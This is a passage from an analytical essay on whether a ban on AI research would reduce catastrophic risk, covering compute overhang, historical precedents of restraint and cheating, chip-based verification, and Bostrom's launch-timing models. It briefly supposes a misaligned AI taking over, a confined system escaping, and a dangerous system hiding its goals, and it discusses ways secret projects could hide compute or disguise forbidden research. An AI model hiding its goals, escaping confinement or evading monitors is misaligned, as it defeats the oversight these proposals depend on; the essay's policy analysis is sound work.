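An overhang is a stock of unused resources, such as better chips, that builds up during a pause and allows sudden progress when the pause ends. Shah gave the risk of an overhang as another reason to doubt that slowing AI down would help. If chips and algorithms keep improving, a misaligned AI that arrives later will have better ones to use and may take over more easily.

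The size of the overhang depends on what the law covers. Suppose governments freeze the largest training runs for ten years. Each year, chips provide 1.4 times as much computation per dollar, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds. After ten years, the same budget would pay for the equivalent of 1.7 million times as much training. If the law also stopped research on algorithms, the budget would pay for 29 times as much. If it stopped improvements in chips as well, no overhang would build up. These figures are simplified, since a freeze on training would probably slow both kinds of progress anyway. Overhang is therefore a stronger objection to a limit on training than to a ban on research, so long as few people break the ban.

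Some people conclude that developers should use each advance as soon as it becomes available. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, argued that avoiding the method would lead people to underestimate AI for longer and then face faster, more abrupt change. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* counters that progress grows exponentially, so a small acceleration now can make a lethal system arrive considerably sooner, and that many small accelerations would add up if every safety researcher reasoned this way.

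Anyone who makes the overhang argument also has to explain why a sudden jump after a ban is worse than having had the more powerful systems all along, because developers would usually be catching up with the level they would have reached without the ban. The strongest answer is that a jump shortens the stage at which systems are worth studying but not yet dangerous.

Suppose developers would normally take four years to pass through this stage, but only one year after a ten-year ban. If the ban allowed safety research to continue, researchers would gain ten early years and lose three late ones. That would be a net gain only if a late year is worth less than three and a third early ones. One commenter on Grace's essay guessed that a late year might be worth ten early ones, which would make the ban a net loss. Grace considers it plausible that the best time to slow down is later, but says the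 argument could go either way.

Governments could also release an overhang gradually. Carlsmith would keep the restraints in place and make developers meet a safety standard before each new stage, and he warns against imagining a single pause after which the race resumes unchanged. The first limit after the freeze might allow only ten times as much training as before, and evaluators could study the result before anyone raised the limit again. This works if governments are still in control when the ban ends, but not if the ban collapses because one of them withdraws.

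### What happens to safety research

A ban that stops safety research may also leave AI development as dangerous when it resumes as it was before. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe when developers resume work after a ban that nobody has breached. The total risk under the ban is then *c* × *q* + (1 − *c*) × *a*. Suppose *p* is 20 percent and *q* is 60 percent. If researchers halve the danger during the ban, *a* is 10 percent, and the ban lowers the total risk if *c* is below one fifth. If they make no progress, *a* is still 20 percent, and any chance of a breach makes the total risk higher than it would have been without the ban. If an overhang raises *a* above 20 percent, the ban raises the total risk even if nobody breaches it.

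Defenders of a ban might reply that other things improve with time. Grace points out that relations between countries change often and that public opinion can change quickly, as it did about COVID-19 in February 2020. Each year of delay also adds eight billion person-years, and only a few of them need to go to useful work on the problem. These are real benefits, but a ban on all AI research would forbid much of the work people would want to do in that time.

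Yudkowsky and Soares suggest using the time a ban provides to make people more intelligent, so that they can solve the alignment problem later. Carlsmith expects methods that work on living brains to take more than a decade. Copying a human brain into a computer would allow faster thought, but he thinks this is still far off and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it. The enhanced researchers would probably also have to study actual AI systems eventually, which would require an exception to the ban.

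Critics also cite the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 as evidence that safety researchers achieve little without advanced systems. Researchers then had nothing like a general intelligence to study, and mostly worked on theory or toy experiments. MIRI, which led much of the theoretical work, has since acknowledged that its efforts failed. This is weak evidence about a ban that began today, because few people worked on safety then and researchers could now study existing models. It still suggests that time alone is not enough, and that a ban should at least leave those models available for study.

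### Losing the experts

Grace argues that governments can slow a field without understanding it. Regulators often do so by accident, because making something work badly is much easier than making it work well. She is probably right about the start of a ban, but enforcing it for decades would take more knowledge. Inspectors would have to distinguish a computer cluster that trains a forbidden model from one that forecasts the weather, and notice when a new method made an old limit useless.

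If nobody trained new experts and 5 percent of the existing ones retired or changed careers each year, fewer than half would be left after fourteen years. The ban would also put many people who know how to build AI out of work, and some might take jobs in secret laboratories. Governments could reduce both problems by employing these experts as inspectors. But inspectors need to study current methods and try them out, so a ban that covers study would again need an exception.

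Lifting a ban may be harder than enforcing it. Carlsmith imagines a regulator within a single country that examines a company's evidence that its next system is safe and keeps the company's methods secret. Rival countries would struggle to trust an international body in the same way. The United States would assume that some of the body's staff might pass American methods to China, where a secret project could use them. Sharing every method openly would avoid this suspicion, but the leading country would lose its advantage and illegal developers could learn from the shared work. Carlsmith thinks neutral evaluators or AI-assisted checks might help, though he has no complete solution.

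Future governments may want to lift a ban even if its supporters meant it to be permanent. If those governments had no experts, they would have to choose between keeping a ban that was no longer necessary and ending it without knowing whether that was safe.

### Carlsmith's case for brakes

Despite these problems, Carlsmith wants governments and companies to be able to slow AI down when safety requires it. He argues that anyone who admits humanity might need this restraint to survive, yet refuses to prepare for it, has in effect accepted that humanity will die if the restraint does prove necessary. He is more hopeful about regulation within a country than about agreements between rivals, but fairly pessimistic about both.

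One of Carlsmith's greatest worries is that algorithms would keep improving during a pause. He uses an estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halves every eight months. If that rate continued, a developer with a tenth of the paused leader's computation would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips. He doubts it could do so for decades, but he expects the first few years to be the most valuable for safety research.

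He also fears that restraint could put too much power in too few hands. A national AI regulator need not control powerful AI itself, just as an aviation regulator can certify aircraft without building any. No neutral authority of this kind exists between countries, so governments might merge their projects or let one dominant power enforce the rules. Restraint could also cost democracies their lead over authoritarian states. Both outcomes could occur without an AI catastrophe, so the break-even test does not count them, and a ban that passes the test could still leave the world worse off.

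Carlsmith disagrees with advocates who would give up technical safety work and campaign almost exclusively for a ban. He thinks safety research could make the difference in many plausible futures, some with substantial restraint and some without. Abandoning it would make sense only for someone highly confident that humanity could not survive without a ban lasting several decades. That confidence is hard to justify, since even Yudkowsky and Soares expect some people to break the law. If the ban fails, the world will need whatever safety methods researchers have developed by then.

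Campaigns for restraint can also compete with safety work for people and attention. Shah said he preferred to use his limited resources to get developers to use good alignment techniques, though he added that this reason was specific to him. segyges argues more broadly in *Against Doom and Pause AI* that pause advocacy can make it harder to win support for interpretability research, which studies how models work inside, and for safety evaluations and release criteria. Campaigning can have this effect even if no government ever passes a ban. The effect may be small when different people do the two kinds of work, and a campaign that convinces the public of the danger could bring money and recruits to safety research.

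### From a training limit to a taboo on thought

Whether a ban could raise the risk of catastrophe depends on how much it restricts. A ban on particular uses is the least likely to raise it, because researchers can keep working openly and inspectors can keep learning from them. But such a ban does little to prevent a catastrophe inside a laboratory, and if people use only weak systems for years, they may be unprepared when stronger ones become available.

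A limit on training could lower the risk much more. Large training runs need many chips, which are hard to hide, and safety researchers can still study existing models. The limit's main weakness is overhang, since chips and algorithms keep improving. If a government tightens the limit as algorithms improve and later relaxes it in steps, the limit has a good chance of passing the break-even test, at least for a few years.

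Restricting publication slows the spread of dangerous methods, including to people who would break a limit on training. It can also hide mistakes, so it works best when authorised researchers and inspectors still share results with one another, as Szilard proposed for physics.

A full ban on research leaves the smallest overhang if people obey it, but it worsens every other way a ban can raise the risk. Safety work stops, experts leave the field, and the remaining projects have to hide, which is easier for small projects than for large training runs. Such a ban can still lower the risk if *p* is very high or if governments can keep breaches rare. For someone who puts *p* at a few percent, it is likely to backfire unless enforcement is extremely good. Exempting supervised safety research would remove some of the worst problems.

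A taboo on discussing or thinking about AI is the kind of ban most likely to backfire. Grace observes that people often coordinate without a treaty. Almost nobody eats sand, because everyone knows it is a bad idea, and many countries have avoided human cloning without an explicit agreement. If AI is dangerous enough, widespread knowledge of the danger could restrain people in the same way. A stigma against building AI might strengthen that restraint, but a taboo on the subject would prevent people from learning why they should not build it.

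## Whether a research ban could be enforced

The break-even test depends partly on the chance that someone breaks a ban and builds powerful AI. No government has yet banned AI research, so any estimate of that chance has to start from attempts to restrain other technologies.

### Four cases of restraint and one of cheating

| Case | Restriction | What would reveal a breach | Incentive to breach | How long it held |
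|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Laws in dozens of countries against producing a cloned baby | A child with the same genes as an older person | Weak | Since the late 1990s, with no confirmed breach |
| Geoengineering experiments | Mainly public opposition to releasing particles that would cool the planet | Outdoor equipment, permit requests, publicity | Weak so far | Since about 2010, with small breaches |
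| Nuclear power in the United States | Safety rules that made new plants very expensive | A reactor | Moderate, since other fuels can replace it | 35 years between construction starts (1978 to 2013) |
| Recombinant DNA (joining genes from different organisms) | A voluntary halt, then rules that prohibited the most dangerous experiments | Papers, colleagues, funders | Strong for some experiments | Months for the halt, a few years for most of the rules |
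| Soviet biological weapons | A treaty against developing or stockpiling them | Defectors, accidents | Strong | Never, though Soviet officials denied the breach for years |

Restraint lasted longest where few people had much to gain by breaking it, or where nobody could hide a breach.

The laws on cloning did not stop cloning research. In 2013 a team in Oregon made stem cells from cloned human embryos, and in 2018 researchers in Shanghai announced that they had cloned monkeys. The laws mostly restrain one use of the research, whereas a Butlerian ban would have to stop the steps that lead to superintelligence. Governments may also learn of a breach only when it is complete. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a court jailed him the following year. His sentence may deter others, but punishment would come too late if someone had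 already built superintelligence.

Harvard researchers called off a geoengineering balloon flight in Sweden in 2021 after environmental and Indigenous groups objected, although the flight would only have tested equipment. The next year, a small American company released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico without permission. Outsiders found out because the company was selling credits for the cooling and wanted publicity. Meanwhile, the opposition did little to stop climate scientists from studying geoengineering with computer models.

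In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000, but it supplied only about a fifth. In "Can a technology really be stopped?", from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite nuclear power as evidence that governments can stop a technology, though they think nuclear power deserved better treatment. But France and China kept building reactors, and American engineers could still study them. The United States could also restrict its own plants regardless of what other countries did, whereas a ban on AI would fail if one capable country ignored it.

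The limits on recombinant DNA are the closest precedent for a research ban. Biologists paused some experiments in 1974, and at a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975 they agreed on guidelines for resuming. Scher and colleagues note that the guidelines prohibited some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA that contained toxin genes. Biologists could do most of what they wanted if they took precautions, and officials relaxed the rules within a few years as fears faded. Even so, in 1977 a San Francisco group competing to clone the insulin gene used genetic material that officials had not yet certified, and the press soon reported it. A ban on AI research would require researchers to give up far more of their work for a far longer time.

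The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme, hiding part of it in a network of civilian pharmaceutical institutes. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, but the convention did not provide for routine inspections, and the same laboratories could plausibly make vaccines. Western governments suspected a breach, especially after the anthrax deaths at Sverdlovsk, but learned the scale of the programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the breach in 1992.

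As in the Soviet case, a government may expect an enormous advantage from violating an AI research ban, and it can disguise forbidden work as permitted work. The main difference is that AI research often needs large computers.

### Abandoned technologies and hidden breaches

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that restraint is more common than it looks. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The physicist Edward Teller's planned ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built.

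Maas thinks people overlook cases of restraint because they remember the weapons that get built when arms control fails and forget the projects that were abandoned. Later observers may also assume that a government gave up a technology because it would never have worked, when the real reason was its risks or a treaty. Sometimes that assumption is right, and Maas accepts that several of his cases reflect high costs or political infighting. He also concedes that AI lacks some of the features that made restraint easier, such as a long development period with nothing to sell.

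Secret breaches, by contrast, make bans look more successful than they were. If ten of 20 bans are secretly breached and only five of the breaches are discovered, the recorded failure rate will be 25 percent when the true rate is 50 percent. A historian writing in 1985 might have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a success because the Soviet Union's secret violation of it had not yet been confirmed.

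These two errors concern different questions, so they don't cancel out. Maas's cases are evidence that governments can decide to leave a promising technology alone. They provide little evidence about whether a government that wants the technology will obey a ban, and the hidden breaches matter more for that question. Maas therefore gives good reason to think countries might agree to a ban on AI research, but not that they could trust one another to keep it without inspections.

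### Chips and electricity

Inspectors are most likely to find a breach that needs a large data centre. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and only about 500 data centres in the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts. A site that large needs substantial power lines or its own generators, as well as cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

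Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide enforcement into three tasks: preventing misuse of monitored chips, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect monitoring and tracking to remain feasible even if dangerous AI comes to need far fewer chips. Inspectors can shut down a monitored site as a last resort. Governments can also halt production, because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, and another, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. But finding hidden chips gets harder as the sites get smaller. Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

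More efficient chips would weaken this method. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the work chips do per watt grows 1.6 times each year. At that rate, a site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s would need only 10 megawatts after about five and a half years. This trend supports the MIRI draft's restrictions on chip design.

Many chips are already hard to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, which used public sources to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI identified the sites of only 15 percent, though it looked only for large sites. A hidden site with 1 percent of the 4.5 million untraced chips would have 45,000. MIRI's Peter Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000. Governments could trace more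 chips by demanding sales records, but smugglers don't provide them. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

A government could also put a large data center where satellites cannot easily see it. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that an underwater site with the computing power of 100,000 H100s is technically feasible, but only under demanding conditions. A data center in a mine would be much easier to maintain, and a government could pass off its construction as ordinary mining. Inspectors would be most likely to notice an underwater site during construction, by watching the few factories that make large pressure vessels and the ships that lay power cables. On land, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using suppliers' records and checking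 building designs for hidden rooms. These methods work better against future sites than against finished ones.

### Papers and private ideas

Published research is easy to find, since it can help others only if they can read it. The International Atomic Energy Agency already searches scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Aaron Scher, MIRI, 2026) suggests doing the same for AI. A halt in publishing can also reveal secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb. A ban on publishing AI research would remove this clue, because researchers outside secret projects would stop publishing too.

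Private work on algorithms leaves much less trace. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training advances used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024. Someone limited to eight H100s could have developed about half of them. That hardware costs about $250,000 and draws about ten kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

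The other half of the advances needed more computation, and among those that used significant resources, the amount required doubled each year. Engineers also report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. A hidden team could therefore produce promising ideas but would struggle to tell which ones would work at scale. This is some protection, though not against a team that also has a hidden data centre. It also doesn't cover every advance, since *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that some new algorithms improve models even at low levels of computation.

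Policing ideas also requires more intrusion than policing hardware. An inspector can tell that a building is full of AI chips by walking in, without knowing what the owner believes or intends. To tell whether a mathematician is working on a forbidden training method, an inspector may have to read her notes and code, question her colleagues, and understand the work well enough to classify it.

False alarms make a ban on research even harder to enforce against researchers than against data centres. Suppose a test catches 80 percent of violators and wrongly accuses 5 percent of innocent people. If 100 of the 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences are breaking the law, the test will flag 80 violators and about 3,500 innocent people. A test that wrongly flags 5 percent of 500 large data centres will produce only 25 false alarms, and inspectors can settle each with a visit. Investigating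 3,500 researchers would take far longer, and the searches could seriously harm innocent people.

Scher examines 28 ways of enforcing research restrictions, including interviews, search warrants, sting operations and lie detectors, which scientists do not consider reliable for screening. He thinks whistleblowers and traditional intelligence work would be the most effective ways to find secret projects. As an example of rewarding informants, he cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid more than $2 billion since 2010 to people who reported financial misconduct. Whistleblowing is also less intrusive than most of the other methods, because the information comes from someone who already has it.

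Deterrence may achieve more than detection. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, a figure he calls speculative. Progress might fall by less than effort does, because researchers often duplicate one another's work. If progress grows with the square root of effort, a tenth of the effort would still produce about a third of the progress. A ban would then extend a safety margin of 4.2 years to about 13 years, which is a large gain but well short of a permanent stop. If progress instead fell in proportion to effort, the margin would last 42 years.

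### Inspections under the draft agreement

The November 2025 draft relies mainly on controlling chips. Countries would have 120 days to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it into declared facilities. They would then update a register every 90 days. Scher and colleagues expect to bring clusters above 10,000 chips under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 chips, which suggests that countries would miss the 120-day deadline for the smallest clusters.

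Inside the declared facilities, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the owners had described it truthfully. If the inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owners would have to turn the chips off. Inspectors from both the United States and China would check the code and consent in writing before any training run that needs approval.

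These code checks would also help enforce the research ban. A secret team might discover a better algorithm using eight chips, but it could not use that algorithm openly on a large monitored cluster, because inspectors would see that the algorithm was not on the approved list. To benefit from the discovery, the team would also need a large hidden cluster.

Each country would also create an agency to keep in touch with researchers working in fields close to the banned ones and to punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Informants could receive asylum with their families, and employers could not enforce confidentiality agreements against them. The draft's precedents include a centre founded in 1994 to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work. Providing such work is cheaper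 than catching violators afterwards.

The weakest part of the plan is the procedure for inspecting a suspected secret site. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only if the agreement's Executive Council unanimously approved the inspection. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse such an inspection, but Scher notes that nobody has ever used that convention's procedure. Blocking an inspection under the plan would at least arouse suspicion, and both countries would keep their own spies and satellites.

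If a country cheated, the others could impose sanctions, sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. These threats might deter a small state, but they are much less credible against the United States or China, because an attack on either could start a nuclear war.

A ban with these checks would probably stop most companies and universities, because they depend on customers, public funding and staff who want to avoid prison. It would be much less effective against a secret project run by the American or Chinese government, since both have chips, expert researchers and military sites they would be reluctant to open to inspectors. The chance that one of these governments would cheat over several decades is too high to ignore, though five historical cases are too few to estimate it precisely.

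### When AI systems do the research

Interviews and employment checks work best when people do the research. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and the figure is only a rough guide because Anthropic used its own models to rate how much Claude had led. That same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully had needed human intervention.

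A ban that applied only to human researchers would miss the research that AI models already do. The draft agreement covers prohibited research by people or AI, but it would let people keep running existing models. Scher and colleagues judged that models in August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of advancing AI research much. That assumption is harder to defend a year later. Inspectors might now have to check what existing models are doing, as well as whether anyone is training new ones.

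Work by AI systems on monitored computers is easier to inspect than work by people. A mathematician can think about an algorithm on a walk and leave no record, but a model needs chips, and everything the model reads and writes can be scanned by software for signs of forbidden research. Scher adds that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Users could still disguise forbidden research as permitted work, much as they already disguise requests to get around chatbot filters.

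The more chips a secret project uses, the easier it is to detect, but a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. Suppose a secret project wants to run 1,000 copies of a model at once. If each copy needs eight H100s, the project will need 8,000 chips and draw about 10 megawatts, which is near the limit of what satellites reliably detect. If 50 copies can share eight chips, it will need only 160 chips and about 0.2 megawatts, and could fit in an ordinary building. Experiments would take more chips, so a project trying to keep up with a leading company would be easier to find than a slower one.

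Capable open models, which anyone can download, make enforcement much harder. Barnett reports that the weights (the numbers that training produces) of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Governments can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, and a country that deletes its copies has no reliable way to prove it. Scher suggests that the knowledge outsiders can get from the open-source community may be several months behind that of the leading companies. If open models lag by a similar amount, one might match Claude's August 2026 performance within about a year.

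Such a model would still need people to direct it, and they could reveal the project. An open model that could do AI research without experts would be a more serious problem, because a secret project would then need chips but hardly any researchers. Governments would have few people to recruit or interview, and there would be few potential whistleblowers. They would lose much of the benefit of human sources, which Scher considers among the best ways to find secret projects.

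Governments could try to prevent this by restricting the release of models that can do AI research, or by allowing monitored chips to run only approved models. Scher also suggests limiting computer code to 5 percent of a new model's training data. But nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do, so officials might approve a dangerous one by mistake. If governments reach an agreement before anyone releases a model that can do AI research by itself, they could concentrate on large data centres and the supply of new chips. If they reach one afterwards, they would also have to find clusters of only a few chips, which no known method can do reliably.

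## What delay costs and what it buys

A ban that passes the break-even test could still lead to more deaths than it prevents. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence with the right goals might prevent most of those deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) weighs these deaths against the risk that superintelligence kills everyone. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation. The patient may die in surgery, but will die of the disease without it, and may die while waiting for a better surgeon.

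### Now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. He assumes that without it, the average person has 40 years left to live. With it, he supposes that medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching kills everyone with probability *x*, it gives (1 − *x*) × 1,400 expected years, which is more than 40 whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence would raise remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the break-even risk falls to about 33 percent.

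The exact length of the longer life matters less than who receives the treatment. Even 400 years would give a break-even risk of 90 percent. Bostrom assumes that everyone receives the treatment. If only one person in ten did, the average would be 176 years and the break-even risk about 77 percent, but the other nine would face the same danger without any benefit.

### When waiting is worth it

Developers could also postpone a launch while researchers make it safer. In Bostrom's next model, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year, while 2.5 percent of people die each year from ordinary causes. The table gives the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for a starting risk of 50 percent. Each column adds one assumption to those in the column to its left.

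| Yearly fall in risk | Years of life only | Discounting at 3% a year | Later life twice as good | Aversion to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Launch now | Never | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

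Discounting means valuing a year of life less the later it comes. It favours waiting because it reduces the value of the distant centuries that a successful launch would add. If life after the launch would be better as well as longer, people have a reason to launch sooner. Risk aversion also favours waiting. Few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, even though the toss wouldn't change the number of years they could expect on average. Bostrom represents this by making each additional year worth slightly less than the one before.

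The best wait is short when safety research is very fast, because it soon removes most of the risk, and also when it is very slow, because people die while the risk hardly changes. The best wait is longest when the starting risk is high and research reduces it slowly but meaningfully. With discounting, if the risk starts at 80 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the best wait is about 76 years, by which time most people now alive would be dead.

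In the last column, where the risk falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is after 8.4 years, when the launch still has a 20.6 percent chance of killing everyone. Waiting longer would lower that risk, but in the model the people who died in the meantime would lose more than the survivors gained.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

These models assume that developers could launch a superintelligence at any time. Bostrom then distinguishes the years before anyone can build one from a deliberate pause between that point and full deployment. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers can study the actual system in confinement and use its help, and to slow as they run out of easy problems.

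In one of his scenarios, the capability is five years away, and until then the risk falls by 5 percent a year. Once it arrives, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about three and a half months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five years after that, and 2 percent from then on. If a launch today would carry a risk of 50 percent, the best pause is 1.3 years, and the risk at launch is about 20 percent. The first three and a half months of the pause cut the risk by 30 percent, which is more than the five years before the pause did.

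If people could also shorten those five years, the best plan in this scenario would be to skip them and then pause for the same 1.3 years. The launch would come five years sooner, with a risk of about 26 percent instead of 20. Bostrom sums up his findings as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to slow down before deploying it.

Bostrom also adds safety tests. A system takes a test each time its risk has fallen by another fifth, and it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Developers don't know the starting risk, which could be anything from 1 to 99 percent. In the same scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another scenario, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. Testing still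 helps there, because developers can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Bostrom warns that testing helps only if the people in charge let the results change their decision.

The advice depends on rates of progress that Bostrom chose for illustration. It also assumes that nothing terrible happens during the pause, while developers confine a system capable of killing everyone. If the system could escape, or a thief could copy it, the pause would carry much of the danger it was meant to reduce. People who expect a dangerous system to hide its goals will doubt that access to it brings such rapid progress.

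### A simplified rule

A short formula captures most of the timing argument. Let *p* be the current risk of a launch, *k* the yearly rate at which safety research reduces it, and *m* the background hazard, the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from causes other than advanced AI. Waiting lowers the risk by *k* × *p* a year. It costs *m* × (1 − *p*) a year, because *m* is the chance of dying before the launch and 1 − *p* is the chance that the launch would have gone well. The best time to launch is when the two are equal, which happens when

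*p* = *m* ÷ (*m* + *k*)

The rule is based only on the chance of reaching a successful launch, and leaves out the value of the years before it. With Bostrom's figures this makes little difference. If *k* is 10 percent, *m* is 2.5 percent and the risk starts at 50 percent, the best time to launch under the rule is when the risk falls to 20 percent, after about 9 years. His full formula gives 19 percent, after 9.4 years.

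For humanity, the background hazard is the chance of extinction, which is far lower than a person's chance of dying. If the chance of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, the rule implies launching after about 39 years, when the risk from launching has fallen to about 1 percent.

| | Launch now | After 9 years | After 39 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at launch | 50% | 20% | 1% |
| Chance that a person now alive survives to a successful launch | 50% | 64% | 37% |
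| Chance that humanity survives to a successful launch | 50% | 79% | 95% |

Waiting 39 years instead of 9 raises humanity's chance by 16 percentage points and lowers the average living person's chance by 27. The best date for humanity can therefore differ from the best date for people alive today, even if nobody is mistaken about AI.

An earlier forum post, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), reached a similar result. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and he worried that a larger risk would be rational for selfish people who valued their own survival. He warned that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. A technique that cuts the risk from 50 to 20 percent could lead a selfish developer to launch at once, even though humanity would do better to wait.

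The figure of 0.1 percent is a guess. The charity evaluator GiveWell cites a survey at a conference of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where the median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, including 5 points from AI. Spread over 85 years, the other 14 points come to about 0.18 percent a year. Under the rule, humanity would then launch at a risk of 1.8 percent, after about 33 years, so the waiting time changes proportionally less than the hazard does.

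The individual hazard needs a larger correction. Bostrom chose 2.5 percent a year because it matches an average of 40 remaining years of life, but at that rate 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die next year. The actual number is about 62 million, or 0.8 percent, based on 170,000 deaths a day. A constant death rate hides the fact that most people now alive are young enough to wait. At 0.8 percent, the rule gives a launch at a risk of about 7 percent, after about 19 years. That wait is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but the result suggests that Bostrom's model overstates the harm of a short delay.

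The best date also differs from person to person. With the same 50 percent starting risk, someone with a 10 percent chance of dying each year should want an immediate launch, while someone with a 1 percent chance should want to wait about 17 years. Bostrom observes that people who are old, ill or poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. If policy gives extra weight to the worst off, as many moral theories recommend, the best date is earlier. It is later if years beyond about 70 add little value to a life. Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people tire of old age mainly because of its illnesses and losses, which superintelligence might cure.

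### People now alive and people not yet born

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom uses a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might exist later, for future work. This is surprising because he is best known for the impersonal view.

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that an advanced civilisation could use the energy of the stars to support an enormous number of happy lives, so every second of delay in settling space loses a great many of them. He concluded that reducing existential risk still matters more than speed, because the stars will last for billions of years. Even a long delay loses only a small fraction of the possible future, whereas extinction loses all of it. If the opportunity lasts a billion years, one percent of it is ten million years, so lowering existential risk by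 one percentage point is worth a delay of about that length. Bostrom's own estimate was over ten million years.

The two papers are consistent. Bostrom already recognised in the 2003 paper that someone who cared only about existing people would have more reason to hurry, because those people will die soon. He worked out a different view in detail in each paper.

The impersonal view doesn't justify waiting ten million years, because with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, humanity would almost certainly die out long before the delay ended. Such a delay would be worth it if it were the only way to gain the percentage point and brought no dangers of its own. On the impersonal view, the background hazard is the main drawback of delay, which is why the rule gives a delay of decades rather than millions of years.

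### If a ban stops safety research

A Butlerian ban forbids safety research along with all other AI research, so safety makes no progress (*k* is zero). A launch in 50 years would be as dangerous as one today, and billions of people would have died in the meantime. The rows for no progress in Bostrom's tables therefore contain only two policies, launching now and never launching. If only years of life count, the best policy is never to launch at a risk of 99 percent, but to launch now at 95 percent. With discounting at 3 percent, never launching is best from 50 percent upwards, or from 80 percent if life after launch is also twice as good.

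A permanent ban is therefore consistent for someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain and expects no research to change that, but it makes little sense as a way to gain time. Yudkowsky and Soares want to gain time, but their plan to enhance human intelligence would raise *k* above zero only if the enhanced researchers could study AI.

The impersonal view gives a research ban less support than one might expect. If the extinction hazard from other causes stays at 0.1 percent a year, humanity can expect to last about 1,000 years without superintelligence. If a successful launch would secure a million years, launching now gives more expected years than never launching, as long as the risk of failure is below 99.9 percent. People could avoid this conclusion by reducing the other hazards without superintelligence, for instance by getting rid of nuclear weapons. Continuing safety research is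 a better answer because it makes waiting worthwhile.

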